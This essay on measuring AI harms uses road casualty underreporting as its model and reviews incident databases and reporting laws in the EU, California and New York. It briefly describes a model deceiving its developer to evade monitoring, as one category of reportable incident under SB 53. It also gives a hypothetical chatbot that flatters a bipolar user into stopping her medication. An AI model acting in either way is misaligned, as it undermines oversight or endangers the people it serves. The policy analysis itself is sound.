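# Designing official statistics on AI harms: lessons from the gaps in road casualty reporting

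## How official statistics count harm, and what exists for AI

Most countries publish a yearly count of the people killed and injured on their roads, and most build it from police reports. These counts leave out injured people who never tell the police, and officers misjudge how badly some others are hurt. But researchers have compared police records with hospital records for decades, so they know roughly which injuries the police records miss. The measurement of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) is at a much earlier stage. An "AI harm" is an injury, loss or violation of rights to which an AI system contributed, such as a pensioner's loss of money to a caller with a cloned voice, or a man's arrest after a false face match. Published totals for such harms come mostly from news reports.

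People already use those totals as if they were statistics. Drawing on a public database of media reports, Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, wrote in January that reports of AI-related incidents rose by 50% a year between 2022 and 2024. That rise could mean that AI systems had become more dangerous, that more people were using them, or that journalists had grown more interested. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) criticize raw incident counts mainly for mixing these three causes.

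### The road casualty record

In Britain, "official statistics" has a legal meaning. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Accredited official statistics* defines them as figures produced by Crown bodies, by organisations acting for them, or by organisations named in a statutory order. The regulator holds producers to the standards in *The Code of Practice for Statistics*, and it labels figures "accredited" after independently reviewing them and finding that they comply. Britain's road casualty figures have had that status, under an older name, since February 2013.

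Official road casualty statistics rest on a record known as STATS19, named after the form that police forces traditionally used. The present system dates from 1979. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualty statistics*, a guide to the quality of the data, sets out what the record should include. Someone must have been injured in a collision on the public highway (including footways) that involved at least one vehicle, and the police must have learned of it within 30 days. Pedal cycles and ridden horses count as vehicles, so a cyclist who falls off alone on a public road and breaks a wrist belongs in the record. The definition excludes pedestrians hit by cars in supermarket car parks and crashes that damage only property.

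A police officer records each collision, either at the scene or when a member of the public reports it at a police station. Around a third of collisions are reported at a station, mostly the less serious ones, and several forces now also take reports online. Each collision has one record for its circumstances, one for each vehicle and one for each casualty. Police forces, local authorities and the department then check the data in turn. The department looks for duplicates and collisions outside the definition, and sends implausible records back to whoever supplied them.

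Every casualty falls into one of three grades. "Killed" means the person died of their injuries less than 30 days after the collision, excluding confirmed suicides. "Serious" and "slight" depend on the type of injury, which the police judge shortly after the collision, generally without a medical examination. British road safety policy relies heavily on the number of people killed or seriously injured (KSI).

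TRL (2026), a transport research company, reports that 1,538 people were killed on Great Britain's roads in 2025, 29,918 were killed or seriously injured (KSI), and 127,883 were casualties of any severity. By subtraction, about 28,400 people had serious injuries and about 98,000 had slight ones. Deaths fell by 4% from the year before, while KSI casualties rose by 4%. These are the final results, which the Department for Transport published on 30 July 2026. Its provisional results, published on 28 May as *Reported road casualties Great Britain provisional results 2025*, put deaths at 1,556 and KSI casualties at 29,910. Provisional figures usually lack data from a few police forces, and the department estimates the missing part. Anyone who quotes them can look up when the final figures are due, which is a good part of what makes a statistic official.

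### Two collections of AI incidents

The nearest equivalents for AI are two public collections, neither of which is an official statistic. Both count AI incidents, defined as events in which an AI system led to harm, and one definition also includes events that nearly did.

The older of the two is the AI Incident Database, which was modelled on a public catalogue of software security flaws. According to Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, its aim is to make similar incidents less likely to recur. Its founders did not design it to measure how often incidents happen. Anyone may submit a report, and the website encourages people to do so when in doubt.

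Most submissions are news articles, but some are court filings, academic papers or social media posts. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors had come across an article and passed it on.

Human editors then attach each report to an existing incident or open a new one, so ten articles about one crash should yield a single entry. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to look for a specific event, a harm or near harm, and an AI system without which the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way. Editors do not investigate whether the allegations are true. Atherton and McGregor also warn researchers against treating the database as a census of AI harm, because prominent companies, wealthy countries and English-language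 reporting are likely to be overrepresented.

The database held just over 750 incidents in September 2024 and 1,460 when Mengesha and colleagues counted in 2026. By the end of July its numbering had reached 1,618. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes how the latest 148 entries were added. At least fifteen concern Kosovo, because reports of manipulated election videos there had prompted Atherton to search back through the local press. Another concerns an alleged wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021. Police who learned of a collision five years late would have to leave it out of STATS19. The database has no such limit, so the number of entries added in a quarter is a poor measure of how much harm occurred in that quarter.

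The second collection, which is nearly all automated, comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that starts with a commercial news service, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". The monitor selects the events related to AI, about 1,000 a day. Language models then sort these into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. Other models write the summaries and merge entries that seem to describe the same event. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry.

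Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, so more than a third of its entries recorded no actual harm. In early December 2026 the live listing showed about 19,660 incidents and hazards combined. The newest hazards included a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service and Samsung's plan to unveil a humanoid robot. The OECD fairly describes the site as an "automated media discourse monitor". *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an OECD paper based on the same data, tracks how coverage shifts between 14 themes. The OECD also says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, though they seem to attract more attention.

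The monitor is several times the size of the database, but it does not necessarily cover several times as much harm, because the two use different definitions and the monitor contains more duplicates and more stories about a general pattern instead of one event.

### From a harm to a count

Mengesha and colleagues describe how harms reach a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. The table starts with 1,000 harms and assumes that 70% of those reaching each filter pass it. The 70% figure is invented.

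| Step | What has to happen | Harms left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs in a form that someone can notice | 700 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises that AI played a part | 490 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 343 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches a person who reports it | 240 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 168 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 118 |

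If 70% of harms pass each of the six steps, only about 12% reach the end, because the losses multiply (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). Fixing one step does not help much. If every harm passed the attribution step and nothing else changed, the final share would rise only to 17%.

The pass rates also differ between kinds of harm. When a self-driving car kills someone, there is a body, a vehicle with a company's name on it and a regulator who investigates. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The applicants see only a refusal. None of them can afford to sue, no journalist takes an interest, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the problem. If harms of the first kind passed each step 90% of the time and harms of the second kind 50%, then out of 1,000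 of each, the database would hold 531 of the first and 16 of the second. A reader who assumed the counts reflected how often each harm occurred would wrongly conclude that the first was more than thirty times as common as the second.

Small changes over time build up in the same way. If the pass rate at every step rose from 70% to 75%, the database would record 178 harms instead of 118, an increase of 51% with no change in the harm itself. Booth reported a yearly rise of about that size. Nobody has shown that higher pass rates caused it, but the counts alone cannot rule that out.

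Road injuries go through a similar chain, but the first two steps are much easier. A cyclist knocked down by a van knows that she is hurt and that a van did it. Most of the missing cases are lost later, when people do not tell the police. Someone harmed by AI may not know that they were harmed or that AI was the cause, and better reporting forms would not recover those cases.

### Missing records and misclassified ones

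Two kinds of error can separate a published figure from the truth. The first is the missing record: a harm that belongs in the statistic and is not there. Its size depends on the reporting rate, the share of harms within a statistic's scope that appear in its records:

recorded count = true count × reporting rate

This equation covers only harms within the database's scope. If 700 of the 1,000 harms in the table met the database's definition, the reporting rate would be 118 out of 700, or 17%. The other 300 are excluded by definition, like the collision in the car park, and could be included only if the definition changed.

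The equation has two unknowns, the true count and the reporting rate, and only the recorded count is published. If the recorded count doubles, the true count may have doubled, the reporting rate may have doubled, or both may have risen by about 40%. To tell which, a statistician needs either a second source or a good reason to think that the reporting rate has held steady. The Department for Transport compares STATS19 with hospital admissions and a household travel survey. It also argues that an incomplete record can still show trends as long as people's reporting habits do not change, and it knows of no clear evidence that they have changed nationally. That argument is harder to make for the AI collections, where one editor interested in Kosovo can supply a tenth of the entries in a quarter.

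The second kind of error is misclassification, where a record exists but has the wrong severity, cause or category. In another invented example, 100 people are seriously injured on the roads. The police never learn of 20 of them and record another 15 as slightly injured. The count of all casualties then includes 80 of the 100, but the KSI figure includes only 65. Persuading more people to report would help capture the missing 20, but correcting the 15 misclassified records would require better assessment of injuries.

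For AI, the two errors overlap. If a victim of a voice-cloning scam goes to the police and the officer records an ordinary fraud, the case is counted in the fraud statistics but missing from the AI statistics. Someone could still recover it by searching the fraud files, which is not possible for a harm that nobody recorded. Misclassification can also inflate a count, as when a news story blames AI for a video that turns out to be genuine. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to reclassify or remove such an entry once the claim about AI is no longer supported, but it remains in the total until somebody checks.

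## Which road injuries never reach the police record

Police officers fail to record some of the collisions they hear about, but the Department for Transport believes that a larger number are missing from STATS19 because nobody told the police.

British law often doesn't require drivers to report an injury to the police. Section 170 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 applies to the driver of a motor vehicle after an accident that injures someone else or damages property. The driver must stop and give a name, address and registration number to anyone with good reason to ask, and must also produce proof of insurance if somebody is hurt. A driver who doesn't do all this must report the accident to the police within 24 hours, but one who does has no duty to report it. For example, a van might knock over a pedestrian who gets up, feels shaken, takes the driver's details and learns that night that her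 wrist is broken. Her injury belongs in STATS19, but neither she nor the driver has to report it, and quite possibly neither will.

The duty to report a crash falls only on drivers. A cyclist who skids on ice and breaks a collarbone has no obligation to tell anyone and little reason to, since there is no driver to prosecute or claim against. *Vehicle-related injuries in and around a medium sized Swedish City* (Björnstig, Bylund and Björnstig, 2017) names this lack of interest as one cause of missing records, along with the low priority police give to traffic crashes.

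Some people have a reason to avoid the police. The Department for Transport gives the example of a driver who has been drinking. Others do not know they have to report. Even when someone reports an injury, the officer may never complete the form, or a police force or local authority may lose the record while processing it.

### Comparisons with medical records

Injured people who avoid the police still tend to see a doctor, so researchers can check police counts against medical ones. Elvik (2019), in *A Transport Policy Whose Injury Impacts May Go Unnoticed*, did this for cyclists in Oslo. During 2014 the city's emergency injury clinic made a special record of injured cyclists, including the few whom ambulances took straight to hospital. It counted 1,673 people injured while cycling in traffic. The police had recorded 125, or 7.5%. Elvik split almost all of these cases by severity and by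 whether a motor vehicle was involved:

| Cyclists injured in Oslo, 2014 | Clinic count | Police count | Police as share of clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, crash with a motor vehicle | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Slight, crash with a motor vehicle | 465 | 100 | 21.5% |
| Serious, nobody else involved | 43 | 1 | 2.3% |
| Slight, nobody else involved | 1,142 | 5 | 0.4% |

These shares are rough because Elvik divided one count by the other without matching individual people, and doctors and police define "serious" differently. The 90% is also based on only 20 people. But the differences between the shares are far too large to be explained by these problems. Serious injuries were more likely to reach the police record in both kinds of crash, but whether a motor vehicle was involved mattered more. Relative to the clinic's figures, the police recorded slight injuries from crashes with motor vehicles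 about nine times as often as serious injuries from falls.

Of the 63 seriously injured cyclists, 43 had crashed alone. The police figures show only 19 serious injuries, 18 of them involving a motor vehicle. A city official who saw only those figures might reasonably spend the whole cycling budget on separating bicycles from cars.

Earlier French research found a similar gap. According to Amoros, Chiron and colleagues (2011), in *The injury epidemiology of cyclists based on a road trauma registry*, it showed that an injured cyclist had a 34% chance of appearing in police data after a collision with a motor vehicle and about a 2% chance after a crash involving only the bicycle. For their own study, Amoros and colleagues used a registry covering the county around Lyon instead of police data. About 260 hospital and other health departments contribute to that registry, but it still covers only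 about 80% of injured cyclists. In Britain, a Department for Transport study linking police and health records also found that police record cyclists less well, particularly when nobody else is involved.

Björnstig and colleagues compared all types of road user in and around Umeå, a city in northern Sweden. One hospital and its outpatient clinic treat nearly all the injuries among the area's 148,500 residents, so the medical count is unusually complete. In 2013 they treated 767 people injured in public traffic areas, whose injuries therefore belonged in the official statistics. Police had recorded 232 of them, or 30%. They had recorded 61% of the injured car occupants (148 of 242) and 8% of the injured cyclists (33 of 420).

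Cyclists were less visible in the police record even though their injuries tended to be worse than car occupants'. When crashes off the public road are included, a third of the injured cyclists had more than minor injuries, compared with 9% of the car occupants, and cyclists accounted for 58% of the hospital bed days. The longest stay, 234 days, was by a cyclist who had crashed alone. The medical records also include causes. Of the 580 injured cyclists, 88 blamed an icy road, and only 29 had collided with a car or other four-wheeled motor vehicle. Someone using the hospital's figures would see much more reason to grit and repair roads than someone using the police's.

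Deaths are more likely than injuries to reach the police record, at least in rich countries. The Department for Transport's *Other sources of information on road casualties* (2021) compared police reports with death registrations and found that police in Britain miss very few road deaths, if any. Police usually attend a fatal collision and investigate it thoroughly, whether or not anyone involved wants them to.

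Police records can miss deaths as well as injuries. Bhatti, Razzak and colleagues (2011), in *Differences in police, ambulance, and emergency department reporting of traffic injuries*, studied a 196-kilometre stretch of highway between Karachi and Hala in Pakistan. They took the 2008 records of the highway police, a charitable ambulance service and five hospital emergency departments, and matched them by the time of the crash and the victim's name, age and gender. The police had recorded 27 of the 119 deaths found across the three sources (23%) and 116 of the 1,095 surviving injured people (11%). Many records lacked names, so the totals may count some people twice, but they also leave out anyone whom all three sources missed, and the study did not include hospitals outside Karachi.

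Bhatti and colleagues suggest that Pakistani police have a motive not to record crashes, because their superiors judge them partly on how many occur. They also suggest that poorer road users settle privately to avoid slow and expensive legal procedures. Pedestrians and motorcyclists made up 43% of the injured people in the hospital records but only 8% of those in the police records. Neither explanation has been tested, but the researchers rely on the first when they propose judging officers on how many crashes they attend.

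For *Completeness of police reporting of traffic crashes in Nepal*, researchers asked shopkeepers to write down the crashes they saw outside. Police had recorded only about 20% of the crashes at those places, some of which damaged only property. But they had recorded every death the shopkeepers noted, possibly because each hospital in Nepal has an assigned police representative whose job includes recording road deaths.

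These comparisons suggest that an injury is most likely to reach the police record if it is severe, if someone else was involved, and if some institution has a reason to record it. Severity probably has its effect largely through the other two conditions. When a badly injured person is lying beside a damaged car, an ambulance, a police officer and an insurer get involved, whereas someone who got the same injury falling off a bicycle may be helped only by a friend with a car.

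### What missing records do to trends and rankings

An incomplete record can still show a trend accurately if the reporting rate stays the same. Suppose a country has 1,000 serious road injuries one year and 800 the next, and the police record 40% of them in both years. The published figures fall from 400 to 320, which is the correct 20% drop even though most of the injuries are missing. But if injuries stay at 1,000 and the reporting rate falls from 40% to 32%, the published figures show the same drop although the roads are no safer.

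Unequal reporting rates cause a different problem, shown here with invented numbers:

| | True injuries, year 1 | True injuries, year 2 | Reporting rate, both years | Recorded, year 1 | Recorded, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 600 | 500 | 60% | 360 | 300 |
| Cyclists | 1,000 | 1,200 | 10% | 100 | 120 |
| Total | 1,600 | 1,700 | – | 460 | 420 |

In year 1, more cyclists than car occupants are injured, but the police record shows more than three times as many car occupants as cyclists. The recorded total is also misleading, since it falls by 9% while true injuries rise by 6%. Neither group's reporting rate has changed. The recorded total falls because injuries have shifted from car occupants to cyclists, whose injuries the police are much less likely to record.

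Police in Oslo recorded more injured car occupants than cyclists (348 against 125), but Elvik estimated that more cyclists were actually injured (1,673 against 660). Elvik also modelled the effect of moving a tenth of the city's car travel to walking, cycling and public transport. In one scenario, where most of it went to public transport, the police count fell by 0.5% while the estimated true number of injuries rose by 3.8%. Most of the injuries in that estimate are pedestrians' falls, which Norwegian road statistics exclude by definition, so better reporting to the police would not remove the discrepancy.

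In England, a falling reporting rate may have made serious road injuries appear to decline. Gill, Goldacre and Yeates (2006), in *Changes in safety on England's roads*, found that the police figure for people killed or seriously injured fell from 85.9 per 100,000 residents in 1996 to 59.4 in 2004, a drop of 31%. Over the same years, hospital admissions for traffic injuries went from 90.0 to 91.1 per 100,000. The government was then aiming for a 40% cut in deaths and serious injuries by 2010, and the police figures suggested that it was well on the way.

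The police figure for serious injuries was smaller than the hospital figure in every year, even though the police definition includes every hospital admission and some injuries that need none. For non-fatal injuries, it fell from 90% of the hospital figure in 1996 to 60% in 2004. Gill and colleagues concluded that reporting had probably become less complete. They accepted that injuries too mild for admission might really have declined. They also considered whether hospitals had begun admitting a larger share of injured people, which could have hidden an improvement, but thought this implausible. There was probably some improvement, since admissions lasting at least two days fell by 8% and deaths, which the police record almost completely, fell by 13%. Both falls were much smaller than the 31% fall in the police figure.

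The Department for Transport's *Road casualty statistics* (2024) nevertheless calls STATS19 the most complete and reliable single source for Great Britain, "in particular for monitoring trends over time". Using it to monitor trends assumes that reporting habits have not changed. The best support for that assumption comes from a later period than the one Gill and colleagues studied. Between 2010 and 2019, serious injuries in the police record (adjusted for changes in how officers grade severity) and hospital admissions were both roughly flat or slightly declining. In 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic, serious injuries in the police record fell by 22% and hospital admissions by 17%.

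Cyclists were the exception. Cycle traffic rose by 46% that year and hospital admissions of cyclists rose by 17%, but the police count of seriously injured cyclists rose by only 2%. One plausible reason is that many of the extra injuries came from falls that involved nobody else. The department's assumption therefore looks sound for serious injuries as a whole in that decade, but much weaker for cyclists, whose numbers matter most when a government is trying to get people out of their cars.

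Casualty totals can also change because reporting becomes easier. London's Metropolitan Police let people report collisions online from October 2016. According to the Department for Transport's *Impact of online reporting of road casualties* (2021), London casualties in collisions that members of the public reported themselves, online or at a police station, rose from 4,992 in 2016 to 9,805 in 2019. London's total casualties barely changed (29,902 to 29,745), while the total for forces without online reporting fell by 18%. Without the self-reported cases, London's total fell by 20%, which suggests that easier reporting hid an improvement. The 20% figure may overstate that improvement, because some of the self-reported cases might have reached the police anyway.

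The effect of online reporting varied by area. Hampshire's figures showed no discernible change after it began, and Merseyside's rose at first but returned to their earlier level within three months. The department expects online reporting to add mainly slight injuries and no deaths, so a statistician could still compare deaths before and after the change, but would need to adjust casualty totals before comparing them.

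### AI harms that share these features

AI has no equivalent of the Oslo clinic's count, so nobody can use the same method to calculate which AI harms go unrecorded. What follows is an inference from the road evidence.

Harms that involve one person and a chatbot resemble the cyclist's fall. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a medicine he can safely take, follows a wrong answer and ends up in hospital. The hospital records an overdose. No one else saw the conversation, the chatbot's company may never hear what happened, and the doctor has no particular reason to ask whether a chatbot was involved. If AI harms follow the Oslo pattern, even quite serious cases like this will mostly go unrecorded as AI harms.

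Other people will have reasons to keep quiet. Someone blackmailed with fake sexual images may fear the publicity of a complaint more than losing the money. A customer who loses money because a shop's chatbot gave false information may accept a refund and take the matter no further, much as a pedestrian may accept a driver's details. The refund may be fair, but no public body learns that the chatbot made the error or how often it has done so.

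Harm that builds up slowly is even harder to record. A teenager who gradually drops her friends over a year of talking to an AI companion has no single event to report or date to put on a form. Road statistics offer little help here because they count only injuries from collisions and leave out lung disease from exhaust fumes.

Crashes of self-driving cars are among the AI harms most likely to be recorded, because police already record collisions. If AI harm shifted from these crashes towards harm in private conversations, the recorded total could fall while the true total rose, even if each kind of harm kept its current reporting rate. The table of car occupants and cyclists shows the same effect.

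## Legal duties on AI companies to report incidents

Many road injuries go unrecorded because nobody has to tell the police about them. Some governments now require AI companies to report certain harms from general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, such as chatbots. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) lists four jurisdictions that had adopted such duties by November 2025: China, South Korea, the European Union and California. New York has since passed its own law. The EU and American duties apply only to severe events and only to some companies, so they leave out most of the harms that a national statistic would need to count.

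### The EU's duty on high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as "high-risk", including certain ones used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Article 73 requires the provider of such a system to report any "serious incident", but not near misses, to the authority in the country where the incident happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

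The current text of the European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" of the law. The first report may be incomplete. National authorities must tell the Commission about every serious incident, so the Commission could in principle count them for the whole EU, but the article does not require anyone to publish a count.

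If an AI system is a medical device, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. When an AI tool misreads a scan and a patient's cancer goes untreated, the report should go to the medical device regulator, so a statistician who counted only Article 73 reports would miss it.

The duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the most natural reading is that companies will have little or nothing to report under it before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and as of December 2026 the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are not yet in effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed those rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that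 contains Article 73.

The count will probably also start low. A high-risk system that is on the market before the new dates stays outside the Act until its design changes significantly, although providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. As companies replace or redesign their older systems, the duty will cover more systems each year, so the count will probably rise, possibly for several years, even if AI does no more harm than before.

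Companies also lack final instructions. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance by August 2025 and published a draft that September. The draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), describes reporting as a way to warn authorities early and hold providers accountable. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, it also requires the deployer (the organisation using the system) to report an incident if the provider does not respond to the deployer within 24 hours. The final version had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* covered the July amendments. By then, only a few member states had told the Commission which national body would act as its contact.

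The amendments also changed where some reports go. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, now receives reports on most high-risk systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and on high-risk systems within very large online platforms and search engines. It must then inform the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is located, which may not be where the harm occurred. If a company with its legal representative in Dublin supplies one of these systems and it harms someone in Lisbon, the AI Office informs the Irish authority. If each country counted the reports it received, the harm would appear in Ireland's total and not in Portugal's.

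### The EU's duty on the most capable models

For now, a separate duty in Article 55 matters more. It applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whatever people use them for. These companies must track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets out the details. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, explains that the Commission accepts the code as a way for companies to show that they comply.

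The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

OpenAI has filed at least one serious incident report. The consultant Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If specialists are this unsure which incidents must be reported, the number of reports will depend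 partly on how cautious each company's lawyers are. A company that reports every doubtful case could look more dangerous than a rival that reports none.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning the most powerful ones. They must report "critical safety incidents", and Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
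- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Only the last kind of incident can occur without harming anyone. Developers have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

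As enacted, SB 53 also requires the Office, from January 2027, to send the legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated information about these incidents. Of the duties described here, this one comes closest to producing an official statistic. But the events it covers are so extreme that the total could be zero in many years, and a zero would be very weak evidence about how much harm AI was doing in California.

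New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses California's definition. An earlier version set a much higher threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Under the law as Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in December 2025, companies had 72 hours to report to the state.

| Duty | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
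|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office |
| EU, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority for imminent danger |
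| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, according to the 2025 announcement | New York State |

A single event at a large developer could produce reports in California, New York and Brussels, so adding the three totals would count it three times.

### One harm under each law

Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder talks to a general-purpose chatbot every evening for six weeks, and it increasingly agrees with her that she no longer needs her medication. She stops taking it, becomes severely ill and spends a month in hospital. Suppose also that the conversations contributed to her decision to stop.

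Article 73 would not cover her case, because a general-purpose chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under the Act. Even if she had died, the company would not have to report it under Article 73.

The case is more likely to be reportable under Article 55. If the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk, a month in hospital probably counts as serious harm to health, and the word "indirectly" in the definition allows for a chatbot that was only one of several causes. But the company can report only what it knows. Its records cover the conversations but not the hospital stay, the hospital's records cover only the stay, and neither the woman nor her doctor has any duty to tell the company.

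California and New York would not require a report, because nobody stole the model's weights and the model did not deceive its developer or escape its control in the sense the laws seem to cover. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. Even if 200 users had been hospitalized after similar conversations, a lawyer could argue that these were 200 small incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the field has not settled how to count harm that one model spreads across many people.

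Of the four duties, then, only one might capture the case, and only if someone happened to tell the company.

### Choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems on seven dimensions: the system's goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report.

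The goal of a reporting system shapes most of its other design choices. Some systems are meant to help an industry learn from its mistakes, and others to help a regulator hold companies responsible. Wei and Heim found that few systems do both, because people are less willing to admit mistakes to someone who can fine them. Producing statistics is a third goal, which neither kind of system automatically serves. Engineers can learn a lot from one detailed account of a near-disaster, but statisticians need to know how many similar events went unreported, or at least that the reporting rate has stayed steady.

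The best-known system built for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and other aviation workers report to the space agency NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies took part. A neutral recipient is evidently not enough to get an industry to cooperate. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would join as readily as airlines did, because AI companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

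A neutral agency that receives reports but has no responsibility for safety has less reason than a regulator to keep the number low. Regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad, as Bhatti and colleagues suspected of the Pakistani police. Anonymity encourages people to report but makes the reports harder to use for statistics. Once an agency has removed names and other details, nobody can easily check whether two reports describe the same event or whether a hospital has a record of the injury.

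Near misses are valuable for learning because they are common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Because near misses are so common, a statistical office would have to count them separately. If a hospital with those proportions persuaded its staff to report twice as many harmless incidents, its total would rise by 82% with no increase in injuries.

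A reporting threshold needs to be clear, but companies can exploit a clear threshold too. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules. Companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key and could read the data. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Closing such a loophole improves the law but creates a break in the statistical series, because companies must report events they could previously leave out.

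### Whether compulsion helps

The main argument for compulsory reporting is that it captures more incidents. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in a central US Food and Drug Administration database come from manufacturers who are legally required to submit them. This suggests that the database would hold far fewer reports without a legal duty. The estimate does not measure what share of all harms the manufacturers report.

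Voluntary reporting can work well. In the longer version of their study, Wei and Heim (2025) cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US reach the aviation regulator's records, largely through voluntary reports. A bird strike often leaves a mark on the aircraft, and pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can all report it, but the chatbot case has neither of these advantages.

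Some evidence also suggests that AI companies disclose little about incidents when the law does not specifically require it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents from public databases to the financial filings of the companies that had supplied or used the systems. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company had not disclosed either before the incident or in its next regular filing. American securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, which often excludes harm to strangers, so this is not a fair test of whether they would report to a safety agency. It does suggest that public company documents are a poor substitute for a reporting duty.

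Opponents of compulsory reporting worry first about liability, since a report to the government could become evidence in a lawsuit. Wei and Heim note that companies with this fear may deliberately keep fewer records, in which case some of the information the duty was meant to collect would never be recorded. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from use in court. Legislators could protect the report while leaving the underlying evidence, such as chatbot conversations, available to victims. Companies would then have less reason to withhold reports, but they would still have an incentive to keep fewer records.

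The second objection is the burden on companies. In American cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies impose at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. AI companies that must comply with EU, California and New York law, along with sector rules such as the US federal order on automated vehicle crashes, could end up in a similar position. A shared form would reduce the work, and the EU's acceptance of incomplete first reports already helps a little.

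Companies might also report every doubtful case to avoid a penalty, which would make serious ones harder to find. Clearer thresholds would reduce this but could create loopholes like the one for encrypted data. For counting, too many reports are a smaller problem than too few, because an authority with enough staff to read the reports can discard irrelevant ones but cannot recover missing ones.

Compulsory reporting may also reduce the harm itself. A study cited by Wei and Heim found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general. The researcher could detect the fall because the complaints came from consumers rather than companies. Companies' reports alone might have suggested a rise, since a new duty to report usually increases the number of reports.

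The case for requiring AI companies to report incidents looks strong for deaths and serious injuries, where the burden of reporting is small compared with the harm. It is weaker for minor harms, which are far more common and which companies often never hear about.

### Records that companies do not call incidents

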